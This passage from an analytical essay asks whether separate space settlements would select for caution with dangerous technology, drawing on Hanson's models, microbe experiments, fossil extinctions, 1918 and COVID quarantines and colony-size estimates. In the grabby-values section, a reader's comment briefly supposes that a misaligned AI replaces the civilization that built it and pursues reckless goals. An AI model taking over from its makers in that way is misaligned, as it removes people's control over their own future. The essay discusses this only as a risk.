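The result assumes that colonies differ in their values or can change them, and that they are free to act on them. It also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, that technology has stopped improving, and that the expansion has gone on long enough for the fastest colonists to pull ahead. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that such assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. The model describes what follows if nobody coordinates, and he acknowledged that somebody might. A strong central government could in principle hold every colonist to one standard personality, but only if it acted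 before enough varied colonists had got too far ahead to be threatened or bribed.

In the 2008 chapter, frontier colonists are fairly tolerant of local risks, because these average out over a wide frontier. They might be less tolerant of correlated risks, such as an unknown danger common to a whole region, because one stroke of bad luck could end an entire lineage. They also neglect what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. A catastrophe therefore sets a lineage back in the race if it destroys a colony before the colony reproduces, but hardly affects the lineage if it comes later.

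Hanson's model doesn't automatically favor recklessness, but it leaves very little time for safety testing. In an invented case, colonies grow for 500 years before launching seeds, the seeds fly for another 500, and one seed in a million survives the flight. With the failure rates used above, a reckless colony has a 59 percent chance of lasting long enough to launch, and a prudent one has a 95 percent chance. The reckless lineage can make up the difference by choosing targets about 3 percent nearer, so that more seeds arrive, but it then advances about 1.8 percent more slowly. Prudent colonists therefore advance faster only if their precautions delay each thousand-year generation by less than about 18 years.

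Selection also does not simply favor haste. In the 1998 paper, colonists in several cases do best by waiting until growth at their oasis slows before launching anything, and they will wait indefinitely for investments to pay off if the returns keep up with the moving frontier.

Most settled space would eventually lie far behind the frontier, and selection there might be quite different. Hanson assumes that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it, although weapons that merely destroy it might be within an attacker's means. The first settlers could therefore hold their territory indefinitely. They would descend from whichever frontier colonists happened to leave some people behind, a choice that the race only weakly discourages, so Hanson expects their character to be somewhat arbitrary. He does not model later selection among them. That later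 period resembles the example of a hundred settlements with no room to expand, and selection for prudence is most likely to succeed then. But by that time an uncoordinated expansion has already spread dangerous technology over thousands of star systems, so q has to be correspondingly small.

### Grabby values and the limits of the race

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalizes Hanson's idea from strategies to values. Some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilizations and AI systems that control the most resources should tend to have these "grabby" values. An agent that values expansion for its own sake will colonize more than one that worries about polluting space. The essay calls the existence of this effect trivially true and treats its strength as the open question.

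Selection could happen within a civilization or between civilizations. Within a civilization, it continues only until some set of values becomes permanent, perhaps because an AI enforces it. If that happens early, only competition with other civilizations remains, and according to the essay this would probably be a much weaker influence. Selection among settlements founded from Earth would be selection within a civilization, and the settlements would have room to diverge if they had independent governments.

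In a discussion below the essay, its author applied the thesis to caution by imagining two groups, "pure grabbers" and "safe grabbers", who favor expansion only if it is done safely. If the groups race separately, the pure grabbers should win, other things being equal, for the same reason that AI companies focused on capability should beat those focused on safety. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers to make their work safer, they slow that group down, and it gradually removes the safe grabbers who push hardest. The argument depends heavily on "other things being equal", which sets aside the possibility that the pure grabbers destroy themselves first.

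In another comment, Will Aldred reintroduced that possibility. He listed self-destruction as a filter against values that lead to, for example, reckless nuclear threats, alongside a filter that favors the desire to colonize. He added that AI might undo much of this selection. If a misaligned AI replaces the civilization that built it, its goals may have little to do with the values that helped its makers survive earlier dangers, so a cautious society could be replaced by a reckless AI.

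One skeptic replied that selection needs many different agents competing for a long time, and that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat grabbier than average. Another pointed out that if travel near the speed of light turns out to be easy, slightly grabby civilizations will expand about as fast as extremely grabby ones, so the speed limit would remove most of the advantage of wanting to expand more.

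Carl Shulman had made a more fundamental reply to Hanson in 2012. He imagined two neighboring civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy, expand at nearly full speed, and start making happy lives once there is little left to claim. Their probes need to carry only a few extra instructions, in a memory already full of engineering and astronomical data. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, far less than the differences luck would produce.

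The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the waves run out of reachable space long before even that handicap proves decisive, as it eventually would in an infinite universe. If two waves start ten light-years apart and spread freely in straight lines, a wave that is slower by a small fraction f still gets everything inside a sphere about 10/f light-years across. When f is one part in a trillion, that sphere is ten trillion light-years across, far larger than the reachable region, so the slower wave gets about half of that region.

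Shulman's reply works for goals that can be postponed, but caution often can't be, because a settlement has to test a dangerous machine before running it. If precautions slow a lineage by 1 percent, after allowing for the disasters they prevent, the sphere shrinks to a thousand light-years across and contains roughly two million of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars. That is plenty to support the claim that someone will survive, but far too few for cautious lineages to dominate the future unless the reckless majority later ruins itself without harming them.

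Shulman also argued that digital minds can resist mutation far better than living things by comparing spare copies of their data and correcting errors. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same point about AI systems able to do the full range of human mental work, which could preserve a goal such as a ban on certain weapons with very little risk of copying errors. Copying accuracy affects whether settlements pass on their caution. In the earlier example, suppose that 1 percent of prudent settlements turn reckless each century and none turn back. The reckless share then never settles below 11 percent. If 5 percent turn reckless each century, the share settles at 55 percent, and if more than about 9 percent do, reckless settlements take over completely. Faithful copying would largely prevent these changes, but it would preserve recklessness just as well and leave fewer new variants for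 selection to act on.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He names three conditions that could each in principle prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders. The first two are very hard to arrange between settlements light-years apart. A defensive advantage would let a slow and careful settlement keep what it has, but would not help it reach empty star systems before its rivals do.

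### Merging cultures on Earth

Hanson has recently come close to arguing that a single world culture is less safe than competition among many settlements. According to the list in *My Culture Posts*, he set out his case in an April 2024 essay, "Beware Cultural Drift", and followed it with dozens of posts. He was still developing it in October 2026.

Hanson's argument, which *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes at length, starts from a theory, associated with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that humans owe their success mainly to copying useful behavior from one another, and that harmful customs disappeared because the groups that had them did badly. Hanson thinks this process works well today for technology and business methods, where individuals can easily try something new, but badly for deep norms that a whole society shares, such as those about marriage and children. Hundreds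 of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single elite world culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die. Activists also change norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a society last. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and regards falling birth rates as its clearest symptom. He expects population and then innovation to decline, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to build a new civilization over several centuries.

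Hanson's forecast is the weakest part of his argument. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model of population and innovation Hanson relies on, wrote that his results are not a forecast. The essay also quotes the cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. Hanson has also conceded that cheap human-level AI would keep innovation going, but he doubted that it would arrive in the next 50 to 100 years. The essay found that too pessimistic, and AI progress since then has made it look more so.

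*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the more basic objection that selection is working as it should if a liberal culture with few children dies out and the Amish replace it. Someone who values that liberal culture has reason to be upset, but their complaint is about which culture wins. Societies can also correct mistakes without any culture dying out, for example by studying a near miss, copying a more careful neighbor or changing a law.

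If cultures improve only when there are many of them and some fail, a single connected world has stopped that process, and distance between settlements might restart it. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson writes that relatively free expeditions to other stars could produce a galaxy with enough range and cultural variety "to restart a healthy process of cultural evolution". The main obstacle he sees is a stable and restrictive world government that stops the expeditions from leaving. One reader doubted that any such government could last for half a billion years, which is how much longer Hanson thinks Earth can support advanced life.

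Hanson doesn't claim that the colonists' descendants would be more careful with dangerous technology, and his own examples count against the idea. In a 2024 talk he said that the Amish and Mennonites double in number every twenty years, which is a 32-fold increase per century. In the earlier arithmetic, a tenfold difference in the risk of ruin gave the prudent only a 1.10-fold advantage per century. Birth rates would outweigh this advantage until space fills up. Cultural evolution could be healthy in Hanson's sense and still favor large families over care with technology. He also accepts that free colonies would expose Earth to a contest for control with "arbitrarily-strange and powerful descendants".

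Distance might not keep cultures different, either. Hanson blames talk, travel and trade for the merging of cultures on Earth, and only travel and trade are slow within the solar system. A Mars colony that receives Earth's films and arguments twenty minutes late would probably share most of Earth's norms, including its blind spots. Broadcasts can spread a culture even between stars, as long as settlers listen. Real cultural variety might require settlers who deliberately stop listening, like those in Rendall's argument who leave to cut off contact.

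Selection for prudence among separate settlements would require many of them to fail. In a post of October 15, 2026, "Directed Culture Trials", Hanson warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless we find "new ways to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation". Selection among settlements would rely on both, since the settlements would be separated by design and their failures would mean mass death.

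The same process could run much faster among compute enclaves. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson suggests that an economy of digital minds might double every few months, and that cheap copying would push their wages down to subsistence unless regulation prevents it. Poverty, disease and war could then destroy these minds as easily as they destroyed our ancestors, which would greatly strengthen selection. Cultural variety could fall because cheap communication would pull the minds towards one culture, or rise because the change from biological to digital life would force many new customs on them. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is somewhat more hopeful that capitalism could drive cultural evolution among AIs, provided that people neither protect AIs from it nor fear them too much to allow it. But markets would select for minds that cover their costs from month to month.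 A precaution against a disaster that comes once in a thousand years is a net cost in almost every month, so an enclave that dropped it would usually outgrow its careful rivals long before the disaster came.

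## Experiments and historical cases of divided populations

The selection models use invented failure rates. Real divided populations are common, but most also differ in climate, wealth or history, so they reveal little about the effect of distance. The most useful comparisons are those where the separation itself varied. Laboratory experiments provide the cleanest ones, with many copies of each population and many generations, but they use microbes, mites and moths. There are few human cases, and the best concern influenza.

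### Viruses that use up their hosts

The laboratory result closest to selection for prudence comes from phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In a 2006 *Nature* paper, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues described growing the phage T4 and the gut bacterium *E. coli* in a large network of small wells, each with its own population, and varying how the microbes migrated between them. Microbes could move from any well to any other in one treatment, but only over short distances in the other.

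Two kinds of phage, rapacious and prudent, competed in the wells. Rapacious phages entered and left their hosts quickly, so they displaced the slower, prudent phages wherever both had access to the same bacteria. But they killed the bacteria in a well so fast that they produced fewer new viruses than prudent phages did when alone. Rapacious phages evolved when migration was unrestricted, but restricting migration led prudent phages to dominate.

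Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, later found that mutations at a single place in the phage's genome were enough to make it rapacious, and that these mutants were more common under unrestricted migration. A single mutation could therefore produce a rapacious competitor within a prudent population, so restricted migration had to keep working against such mutants throughout the experiment.

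The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains why theorists had expected this result. A highly damaging parasite quickly uses up the hosts around it, until most infected hosts have only infected neighbors. If parasites travel only short distances, such a cluster of infections is likely to die out before it reaches healthy hosts. Milder parasites tend to have healthy hosts nearby, so they keep spreading. When parasites can travel anywhere, the damaging ones can always reach new hosts, even after using up those nearby.

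This illustrates the stronger claim on a small scale, because restraint succeeds when the damage stays close to whoever caused it. Migration only had to be limited to nearby wells, not stopped, since it continued in both treatments.

The phage experiments differ from settlements in two ways that limit the comparison. Phages that overexploited their hosts suffered for it within a few generations, whereas a reckless settlement might prosper for centuries before its disaster, and selection is far weaker when the penalty is so rare. The experimenters also controlled how far the phages could spread, and the phages could not evolve a way around that limit, but a settlement that builds self-replicating machines might also build the means to send them elsewhere.

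Michael Boots and Michael Mealor found a similar effect in larvae of the Indian meal moth, which eat their way through their food. They raised the larvae in soft or hard jelly. Larvae in the hard jelly moved around less, so an infected one kept meeting the same few neighbors. After forty weeks and eight generations, viruses from the hard jelly were three times less infective than those from the soft jelly, according to Yong (2008), *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations*.

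Visher (2022) did not find this in a later experiment with the same moth and virus, reported in *Trade-offs and heterogeneities in host-parasite interactions*. Visher kept larvae in 24 flat plastic cases filled with either loose or sticky food, divided each case into 15 squares, and ten times moved the virus from each square to the same square of a new case with fresh larvae, so that local clusters of infection could persist. Averaged over the two inbred strains of moth, food type had no detectable effect on how infective the virus became (p = 0.90, against a usual threshold of 0.05) or on how much virus each infected larva produced (p = 0.81).

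This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because the sticky food did not confine the infections as planned. The number of infected larvae in a square predicted the next round's number better in the loose food than in the sticky food. Visher suspected that the sticky food had left gaps that larvae could walk through freely. By another measure, infected larvae were more clustered in the sticky food, so it is hard to tell which treatment divided the population more. Anyone relying on a barrier has reason to measure how well it isolates instead of trusting the design.

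Modelers now treat the basic effect as known. *The impact of heterogeneous contact structure on the evolution of pathogen virulence* (O'Neill, White and colleagues, 2026) starts from it and predicts that it becomes stronger when a few "superspreaders" cause most infections. The experiments give better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size or reliability.

Parasites that spread less well can also kill their hosts faster. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) used 24 sets of twelve wells to vary how scarce bacteria were and how closely related the competing phages were. Where bacteria were scarce, the winning phages took about 28 minutes to kill a cell, compared with 31 minutes for the slowest-killing group, which had plenty of bacteria and only one strain of phage per well. The fast killers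 were also worse at spreading to new hosts. The experiment did not vary migration, so it does not contradict Kerr's result, but it is a reason to doubt that selection against disasters that spread would also make settlements safer for their own inhabitants.

### What else uses the links

In 1958, the entomologist Carl Huffaker tested whether dividing up a habitat could keep a predator from wiping out its prey. He used mites that feed on oranges and predatory mites that eat those mites. In simple arrangements of oranges, the predators found and ate all the prey and starved. He then built a maze of 252 oranges with partial barriers of petroleum jelly, and added small wooden posts from which the prey could drift on silk threads. In this maze, both species lasted through three cycles of growth and collapse.

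The maze helped the prey because they could cross it more easily than the predators could, so they kept reaching empty oranges and breeding there before the predators arrived. Barriers that slowed both species equally would not have given the prey this head start. By the same reasoning, settlers gain from wide gaps between settlements only if they can cross the gaps faster than whatever is destroying the settlements behind them.

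Limberger and Wickham (2011), in *Predator Dispersal Determines the Effect of Connectivity on Prey Diversity*, separated the effects of prey movement from those of predator movement. The prey were five species of single-celled ciliates, and the predator was a copepod, a tiny crustacean. Some groups of containers were unconnected, some had links that only the prey could use, and the rest had links open to both prey and predator. Links at first raised the number of prey species in each container, because newcomers replaced species that had died out there by chance. Where the predator could also use the links, it spread between containers, and the links soon reduced the number of prey species instead.

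The probability models largely leave out this conflict. In Ord's model, survivors restore every lost settlement, and the chance that one settlement destroys all the others stays the same. But survivors need ships, shared designs and regular contact to resettle an empty world, and those links could also carry a disaster. Cutting them would lower the spill-over probability but slow resettlement.

Even slight contact between populations may be enough to give parasites most of the advantage they gain from migration. In *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*, bacteria and phages evolved together at several rates of migration, including none. Phages became able to infect a wider range of bacteria as migration increased, but the increase leveled off at about 1 percent migration. When the researchers left out the populations with no migration, they found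 no relationship between migration and host range, so nearly all of the difference was between no contact and slight contact. Low migration also seemed to help the bacteria resist phages from across the network, but more migration reduced that resistance. According to *How does spatial dispersal network affect the evolution of parasite local adaptation?*, movement between populations always led to phages with a broader range of hosts, whatever the network's layout.

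These experiments each used at most a handful of species. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (Meijer, Skiadas and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an earlier team's experiment on communities closer to a natural ecosystem. That team took ten samples from different parts of a compost heap, each containing well over a hundred genera of microbes, and kept two copies of each sample for 48 weeks. One copy stayed closed. The other, open copy received a dose of fluid every two weeks from all ten open copies, filtered to remove bacteria but not viruses.

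A previously unknown phage, which the researchers named Theomophage, was present from the start in four of the ten communities. It was absent or very rare in the closed copies of the other six. Regular mixing allowed it to establish itself in the open copies of five of those six, where it persisted for as long as 38 weeks and evolved rapidly.

Isolation did not protect the four communities that already had the phage. All four closed copies suffered massive outbreaks between the fourth and eighth weeks, at about the same time as their open twins, although nothing passed between them. At its peak, the virus made up 59 percent of all the DNA sequenced from a closed community and 74 percent from an open one. This illustrates Bill Joy's worry that settlers would take their problems with them, since the four communities shared a virus and a suitable host before anyone separated them.

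Even so, none of these outbreaks was a catastrophe. The mix of bacteria changed no more during an outbreak than over similar periods elsewhere. The phage also stayed about ten times rarer in the communities it invaded than in its original ones, perhaps because suitable hosts were scarce there. Differences between communities limited the damage after the barrier failed. Settlements with different biology, software or institutions might gain similar protection, but colonies built to one design would not.

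### Wide ranges and mass extinctions

Fossils provide a much longer record of what happens to populations that have spread out. A genus, or group of closely related species, that lives along many coasts resembles a civilization with many settlements, whereas a single local disaster can wipe out a genus confined to one bay.

In *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk during background and mass extinction*, Payne and Finnegan (2007) used a worldwide database of sea-floor invertebrates spanning more than 500 million years to estimate how a genus's odds of surviving each interval varied with its geographic range. They concluded that range is probably the most consistent predictor of extinction risk in the marine fossil record, but the link was weaker during mass extinctions.

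The later review *Selectivity of mass extinctions* also reports that a wide geographic range clearly aided survival in ordinary times but helped much less in mass extinctions, though it still made a significant difference in at least some of them. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* found the same reduced protection among molluscs, and cautioned that the protection that remained might largely reflect one well-sampled event, the end-Cretaceous extinction. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* found that a wide range also lost its usual benefit in the aftermath of mass extinctions, so the loss of protection could outlast the disaster.

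Payne and Finnegan attribute the difference to the scale of the disturbance. A change that affects the whole world at once strikes similar animals everywhere, so relatives on another coast are little help if they share the same weaknesses. This matches the models of shared causes. It also supports Ord's view that spreading out helps but isn't enough, since a wide range usually gave some protection even in mass extinctions.

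It is less certain that a wide range causes long survival. *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera* (Heim and Peters 2011) describes two explanations for why widespread genera last longer. In the first, distant populations recolonize places where the genus has died out, much as surviving settlements would, and only this explanation gives a reason to found colonies. In the second, a genus that has lasted a long time has had longer to spread, so its wide range is a result of its survival.

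The fossil record covers thousands of genera and dozens of intervals of ordinary risk, but only five major mass extinctions. All five happened on one planet, where populations share an ocean and an atmosphere and can be no more than about 20,000 kilometers apart. Mars shares neither with Earth, so fossils probably understate how well distance between planets would protect against an asteroid or a change of climate. They offer no guidance on disasters that a population creates for itself. They also provide no evidence that survivors become more careful, since animals such as clams could not prevent an asteroid impact even after their ancestors had survived one.

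### How often human groups disappear

Selection for prudence works only if groups fail often enough for their differences to matter. In 1995 the anthropologist Joseph Soltis, with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, used ethnographers' records from several regions of New Guinea to estimate that between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of small societies disappeared each generation. They concluded that at such rates, a custom that helps groups survive would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them.

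A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a tenth of groups have a custom that fully protects them, a tenth of the unprotected groups disappear each generation, and the survivors of both kinds fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The custom then reaches nine-tenths of all groups after about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years. If a fifth of the unprotected groups disappear each generation, it takes about 20 generations, or 500 years.

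With generations of 25 years, the New Guinea rates are between about 6 and 78 percent per century. The selection arithmetic assumed 10 percent for reckless settlements, near the bottom of that range, which is partly why the change took so much longer in that calculation. Even the faster estimate is about as long as the time since the first European voyages to the Americas, and dangerous technologies have appeared much faster than that.

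The New Guinea study measured the speed of selection but did not compare separated groups with connected ones, so it can't show what effect distance has. Its groups lived next to one another. When a group disappeared, it was usually because its neighbors had defeated it in war, and many of the defeated found refuge with other groups. This kind of selection favors customs that help win wars, which may not include caution with dangerous technology. It also leaves most of the losers alive to bring their old habits with them, whereas a settlement that destroys itself leaves no survivors. People may also become careful much faster by copying successful neighbors than by waiting for careless groups to disappear.

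### The two Samoas

The best human evidence about separation comes from the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared eleven island territories, including Australia. Four had a strict quarantine, which required officials to watch all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone land, though in practice they waited five to seven days. Fiji and Tahiti had a partial quarantine, which let travelers without symptoms land immediately. The table omits Tonga because the study's figure for it conflicts with the study's text.

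| Territory | Border policy | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days | under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

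American Samoa and Western Samoa are the clearest comparison because they belong to the same island chain and were about equally remote. Distance gave both an opportunity to protect themselves from the 1918 influenza pandemic, but only American Samoa used it. It began a quarantine on November 23, 1918, and kept the pandemic out. When influenza arrived in 1920, officials recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. Western Samoa let ships land, and one from New Zealand brought the virus across nearly 3,000 kilometers of ocean. Western Samoa lost 19 to 22 percent of its population, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic.

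Without a closed border, remoteness may even have made the epidemic worse in Western Samoa. Food shortages and a lack of medical help added to the deaths there, and people may have had less immunity from earlier outbreaks. New Zealand had no systematic border control either, yet its death rate was about a thirtieth of Western Samoa's. A distant colony that still receives infected visitors could likewise suffer more deaths because it lacks immunity, food or medical help.

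Quarantine does not explain all the differences in the table. New Zealand did far better with no real border control than Fiji did with a partial one, so wealth, crowding and earlier immunity probably mattered a great deal, but McLeod and colleagues lacked the records to separate these influences. Australia and New Zealand were more alike than most pairs in the table, and their death rates differed only about threefold. The researchers found usable records for only 11 of the region's 25 island territories. They doubted that remoteness alone explained the four successes, because influenza reached nearly every other island in the region. The only places they could find with no reported arrival were the remote Lau and Yasawa groups in Fiji.

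Quarantine also worked in places close to infected areas. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* mentions Yerba Buena, a small island just off San Francisco, and Iceland, where quarantine kept the infection out of some districts while it spread in others. Like American Samoa, these places guarded their few entrances.

Most attempts elsewhere failed. Many countries quarantined arriving ships in 1918, according to *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, but they usually acted after the virus had landed or let in infected people who did not yet feel ill. The partial quarantines in Fiji and Tahiti inherently risked letting such people in. This suggests that closing a settlement's border after the first alarm is of little use against anything that spreads before it can be noticed. A settlement would have to inspect everything that arrives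 from the start, even if it seems harmless, and keep doing so through long periods without incident.

Slow travel made the inspectors' work easier. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* points out that ships had often been at sea so long that an infection on board had run its course before they reached port. Officials could also make ships anchor offshore. The long trip to Mars would help inspectors there in the same way, but only against hazards that travel by ship.

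Australia protected New Caledonia by holding outbound ships for seven days before they left for the islands. The infection did not reach New Caledonia until July 1921, a longer delay than in any of the other three places. A small settlement may therefore be safest when the larger places that could endanger it control what they send out, though it then depends on their willingness to do so.

All four of the protected territories eventually caught influenza, so quarantine only delayed infection. The delay helped because the later infections killed fewer people. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the illness there was milder than on the mainland, and the virus may have weakened as it spread, but McLeod and colleagues found no good data to confirm this. The same delay could leave a settlement facing a worse threat if the hazard becomes more dangerous with time, as a weapon under active development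 might.

Influenza also went only where people carried it, whereas a human enemy or a hostile machine could find out that American Samoa was still healthy and look for an unguarded beach. The Samoan comparison is therefore good evidence that a guarded border can stop a hazard that spreads by chance, but it is no evidence about one that seeks out survivors.

### Closed borders in the age of air travel

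By 2009, airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories during the 2009 pandemic* concluded that this air service made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. The islands were as far from the continents as in 1918, but an infected passenger could now arrive before feeling ill.

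Air travel made it easier for COVID-19 to reach remote islands, but governments could still prevent or delay its spread by restricting arrivals. Many Pacific governments closed their borders to nearly all travelers in early 2020, and Samoa, Tonga and Tuvalu had no spread among residents until 2022. New Zealand, which is larger and better connected, eliminated its first outbreak within months and then held most arrivals in supervised quarantine.

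The delay was more clearly useful than in 1918, because by the time the virus spread in Samoa and Tonga, most adults there had received a vaccine that other countries had developed and made. The islands had closed their borders to people but still received goods and knowledge, so their success does not show that a settlement could manage alone. It also depended on somebody elsewhere solving the problem, which would not happen if a disaster had destroyed every place capable of solving it.

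Tonga's border controls failed to keep out COVID-19 after a volcanic eruption and tsunami struck the country in January 2022. Ships and aircraft brought water and supplies. The authorities could hardly refuse the aid, but they tried to unload it without contact. Within weeks, two workers at the port handling the aid tested positive, and the virus began to spread.

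## Evidence on whether a settlement could survive alone

The Pacific islands that closed their borders in 2020 could wait for vaccines from elsewhere. If a disaster destroyed Earth, a Mars colony would have no outside help, so the disaster would stay local only if the colony could survive on its own.

How hard it is for a settlement to survive alone depends on how long the danger lasts. Outlasting a temporary disaster, such as a pandemic that ends within a few years, is easiest and takes full storerooms and plenty of spare parts. Resettling Earth afterward also takes a working ship, fuel and enough healthy people to start again. Full self-sufficiency is hardest, because the settlement must replace everything it uses, including the machines that make its machines.

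For someone to survive a disaster, a settlement needs only as much self-sufficiency as that disaster demands. If disasters are to select for prudence, the surviving settlements must be fully self-sufficient, at least as a group, because the cautious settlements have to carry on for centuries after the reckless ones are gone.

Two readers of Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars* (2023), an essay on space settlement and extinction risk, disagreed about how soon a colony could help. One guessed that a colony that wasn't self-sufficient could start to serve as a backup by 2050 or 2060, if it could wait out a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth and then make a couple of trips back to Earth. The other thought self-sustaining commercial colonies were unlikely within 60 years, unless something like advanced AI or nanotechnology came first.

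### How many people it takes

Published estimates of the smallest workable settlement run from 22 people to a million, mainly because the researchers asked different questions.

Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling*, got the figure of 22 people by simulating a Martian mining colony over 28 years. A nuclear generator supplied steady power, and ships from Earth brought food, and sometimes new settlers, every 78 weeks. A colony passed if it never stayed below ten people for more than about a year and a half. Groups that started with 22 people passed, but groups of 26 and 38 failed, so luck probably mattered a lot. The colonists never had to manage without Earth, so the result doesn't show how many people a settlement would need to survive alone.

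Other estimates are based on the risk of inbreeding. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) found that a crew of 98 could stay healthy over a voyage of about 6,300 years to Proxima Centauri b, a planet of the star nearest the Sun. The simulated crew followed strict rules about who could have children together, and these rules changed with the number of people on board. The simulation left out mutation, natural selection and random genetic drift, and Marin and Beluffi called 98 a lower limit.

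The anthropologist John Moore had earlier proposed a crew of roughly 150 people, based on what he knew about hunter-gatherer bands. But travelers on a sealed ship couldn't find partners in neighboring bands, as hunter-gatherers do. In Marin's 200-year simulation, a crew like Moore's became unhealthily inbred and shrank to about 50 people.

Another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, recommended a crew of 14,000 to 44,000 people. He wanted about 10,000 to arrive in good genetic health even if a catastrophe struck on the way, since a ship's crew has nowhere to flee.

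Smith and Marin later worked together on *World ships* (Hein and colleagues, 2020), a study of slow interstellar craft that suggested dividing a ship into units of about 1,000 people. Each unit could quarantine itself from the others, so a catastrophe in one would be less likely to kill everybody. This applies the argument about distance inside a single ship. The units were modelled on early farming villages, which averaged about 1,100 people but ranged from 18 to 6,000 and dealt with other villages nearby.

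Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, studied a settlement's capacity for work instead of its genes. In his model, a settlement survives if its people have more hours available than the necessary work takes. He set the available time at 31.25 percent of all hours, or about 52 hours a week for every settler, including children and the elderly. Work includes cooking, raising children and the social life that holds a group together.

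A lone settler would have to do the work of every industry and would not have enough time. In a larger group, people share habitats and factories and can specialize. Salotti therefore divides the hours that a lone settler would need for each activity by n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α measures how well people can share that activity. The total for all activities must be less than the available time. For Mars, the total falls below that limit at 110 people.

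The answer depends heavily on α, as a simplified case with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lone settler would need ten times the available hours, and one value of α applies to everything. If α is 0.5, the settlement needs 100 people, because 100^0.5 is 10. If α is 0.4, it needs about 316, and if α is 0.6, it needs about 46. Salotti called his result a rough estimate with numerous assumptions. He also warned that an early accident could sharply reduce what a small group can produce, so settlers should arrive with large stocks.

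The highest population estimates allow for bad luck and a broad economy. *Mars Colonization*, a review article, quotes an estimate by the astronomer Chris Impey of at least 5,000 people for long-term survival. In *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2022) proposed a million people, so that a colony could lose many of them and much of its equipment and still recover. He chose the number because it is about the size of a moderately large city, and did not derive it from a model.

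A few hundred people may therefore be enough genetically if they accept strict rules about having children. The size of the industry they need probably sets the actual minimum population, but none of these estimates is based on a model of an industry that could replace all its own equipment.

### What settlers would still have to import

Astronauts on the International Space Station already recycle much of their air and water, but food is harder to supply. Arguello and colleagues noted that nobody has a proven way to grow it sustainably in low gravity. In a study that Gottlieb cites, Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt estimated that a Martian colony would need at least a hundred years before it could feed a million people. The settlers would live on plants, insects and cell-grown meat, and would need the equivalent of about nine thousand miles of farming tunnels.

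Electronics may be the hardest import to replace. Salotti estimated that modern vehicles, computers and robots last around ten years. A colony that stored one unused spare for every machine might keep going for about twenty, if the spares did not decay. That would outlast many disasters, but the settlers would then have to make their own electronics. Salotti's list of essential activities includes making metals, solar cells, glass and plastics, but not microchips, which on Earth depend on a long chain of specialized suppliers. Settlers on Mars could not fall back on simpler tools as people on Earth could, because they would need machines to breathe.

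The same list includes medicine only as something settlers might choose to make. Stored drugs would cover a short emergency, but many lose strength within years. There seems to be no estimate of how many people it would take to keep a modern hospital supplied from local materials.

Nobody knows whether people can reliably have children in reduced gravity. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb suggested that settlers could give birth in rotating stations above Mars. That might work, but the stations would be more complicated machinery that the colony must be able to rebuild.

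### Two years in a sealed building

The best-known test of whether people can live in a sealed environment is Biosphere 2, a complex of about three acres in Oracle, Arizona. Eight people entered it in September 1991 and stayed for two years. Its rainforest and other miniature ecosystems were supposed to keep the air breathable and the crew fed.

Nick D and Rob S recount that the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 percent to 14.5 percent over 16 months. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic, and staff outside had to pump in oxygen. Scientists later blamed oxygen-consuming bacteria, which multiplied because the soil contained so much peat and compost. The designers had also failed to foresee that trees would grow too weak to hold themselves up without wind.

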